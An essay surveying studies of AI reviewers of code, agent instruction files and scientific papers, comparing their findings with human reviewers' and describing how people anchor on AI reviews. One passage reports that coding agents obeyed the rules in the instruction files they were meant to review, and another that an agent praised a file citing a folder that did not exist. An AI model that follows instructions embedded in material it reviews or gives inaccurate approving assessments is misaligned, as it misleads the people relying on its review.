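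Software inspectors have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Briand and colleagues tested it on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors. For each document, six to eight NASA professionals had separately listed the errors they found. The researchers grouped these professionals into every possible team of two to six and compared six formulas' estimates of the number of errors with the true totals.

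The estimates were usually too low. With two or three readers, no formula was accurate enough to rely on. One of the better formulas for three readers typically fell 27 percent short. At the other extreme, one estimate with three readers was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four readers and a formula that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. Even then, individual estimates varied a good deal.

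They also mention an experiment in which inspectors guessed what share of the errors they had found. The median error of these guesses was zero, so the formula may not be much better than asking experienced people.

Four AI reviews are cheap, but four reviews by the same model are likely to share even more blind spots than reviews by four people. If all the reviewers had the same task and someone has removed the false alarms, the estimate of remaining errors is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to review again, but a low one is only weak evidence that the work is nearly clean.

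### Concerns that AI reviewers did not raise

Both methods measure errors that somebody planted or found, and they show little about problems that only a person familiar with the project would notice. The best evidence on those problems comes from agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. No test can show that an instruction in these files is unnecessary or out of date, so review is the main check.

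Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected the concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files and removed the few that proved wrong. They then ran the standard review commands of three coding agents on 446 of the changes, giving the agents access to the whole project. Two people judged whether each AI review raised the same concerns. Of 1,912 human concerns, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model raised 3.9 percent, Claude Code 3.2 percent and OpenAI's Codex 1.3 percent. All three together raised 6.9 percent.

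The table shows the share that the best of the three agents raised for some kinds of concern.

| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns | Raised by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 4.2% |
| A fact about the project is wrong | 199 | 5.0% |
| The text has no practical value | 146 | 0.7% |
| A command or link won't work | 134 | 6.7% |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5.1% |
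| The structure or formatting is poor | 76 | 2.6% |
| The text is out of date | 69 | 7.2% |
| The text refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0% |
| The text addresses the wrong reader | 32 | 0% |

A third of the human reviewers' concerns were about missing material, and the agents overlooked nearly all of these. The agents also almost never objected that an instruction was pointless. One human reviewer wrote of a passage, "I don't think this does anything useful, it just lists dependencies." In another project, OpenCode praised a file for its correct folder structure, although the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

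Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI reviewers can check facts but fail to notice questions of judgment, such as whether a rule should exist. The table supports this only in part. The agents did badly in every category, and the best one questioned unwanted rules about as often as it caught factual mistakes. It did worse on formatting than on either. The agents caught none of the references to things that never existed, although an agent could have searched the project for them.

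One likely reason is that standard review commands mainly check code for bugs. In the wider collection of 2,870 changes to instruction files, 69 percent also changed other files, which would have drawn the agent's attention away from the instructions. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and hardly discussed the instructions. The researchers did not try a prompt that asked about necessity, missing material or outdated rules, so their study is good evidence of what these products do by default but weaker evidence of what the models could find if asked.

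A second difficulty, specific to these files, is that the agents loaded the file under review as their own instructions, and in several cases they obeyed the rules they were supposed to check. A pipeline could avoid this by supplying the file as ordinary text.

The agents missed substantive concerns. The people who wrote the changes acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55 percent of those that at least one agent raised. However, the study did not credit the agents for finding valid problems that people had overlooked.

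### AI reviews of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models. The table gives the average share of criticisms that were correct, and the share that were also significant and well supported.

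| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. This probably helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the minor ones, though Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter test. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many top-quality criticisms as GPT-5.2.

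About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82 percent of these were correct. A single AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human reviewer's points, almost the same share as a second human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46 percent.

Different models also made similar criticisms. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21 percent of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 3 percent of the pairs from two people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make four points each and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5 percent. If they make ten points each and share five, only 5 of 100 pairs match, although half of each list is still the same. The human reviews were about twice as long, so the real difference is smaller than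 the gap between 21 and 3 percent.

The scientists' comments explain some of the false alarms. The most common complaint was that a model did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 asked for technical details that particle physicists at CERN do not usually publish. In 37 comments, a scientist pointed out that the paper contained what a model had called missing. Claude, for instance, criticized a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for the correction. Together with Litvak's deletions, this suggests that models are weak at judging what is missing from a paper, since they both overlook real gaps and report gaps that aren't there.

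The models were better than people at tedious checks. They compared the researchers' source code with the paper, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long.

Participants at AAAI-26 reported a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in the conference's AI review system. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each, and every paper also had at least two human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 46.6 percent of the reviewers and committee members thought the AI review raised problems a person would have had difficulty catching, while 49.4 percent thought it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

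### People working from an AI review

If people and models find different problems, a team of both should do better than either alone. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors who worked alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. But they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques. Contractors often deleted comments, and added them less often.

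The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24 percent of these cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers similarly poorly. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized.

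In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result with 29 experienced developers. The researchers planted problems in small programs, mostly structural or documentation faults but also some bugs, and gave the developers one of three starting points.

| Starting point | Average number of problems reported | Planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
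| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% (median) |
| A review by ChatGPT | 11.8 | 50% (median) |
| A list of every planted problem, presented as an AI review | 9.6 | usually 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them found few of the rest. They concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on, while developers without an AI review searched more widely and differed more from one another. The extra problems ChatGPT reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

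None of the AI reviews saved time. Even developers who received the complete list took about as long as those who started with nothing, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench paper cites consistent evidence from one company's records of 4,335 proposed changes, where developers acted on many of the AI reviewer's comments but changes took longer on average to close.

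In both experiments, people mainly edited the AI's list, so the team's recall ended up close to the AI's own. This was an improvement when CriticGPT found more bugs than the contractors, but not when ChatGPT was no better than the developers. Current models would provide a much better list, but people would probably still miss anything it left out, and the study of instruction files suggests that it could leave out a lot.

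Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own. This keeps the two searches separate but doesn't save the person any time. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of the idea with 50 students. All of them will first write a review that they can't change later. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue alone for the same amount of time. This control is important because a second look can reveal new errors by itself.
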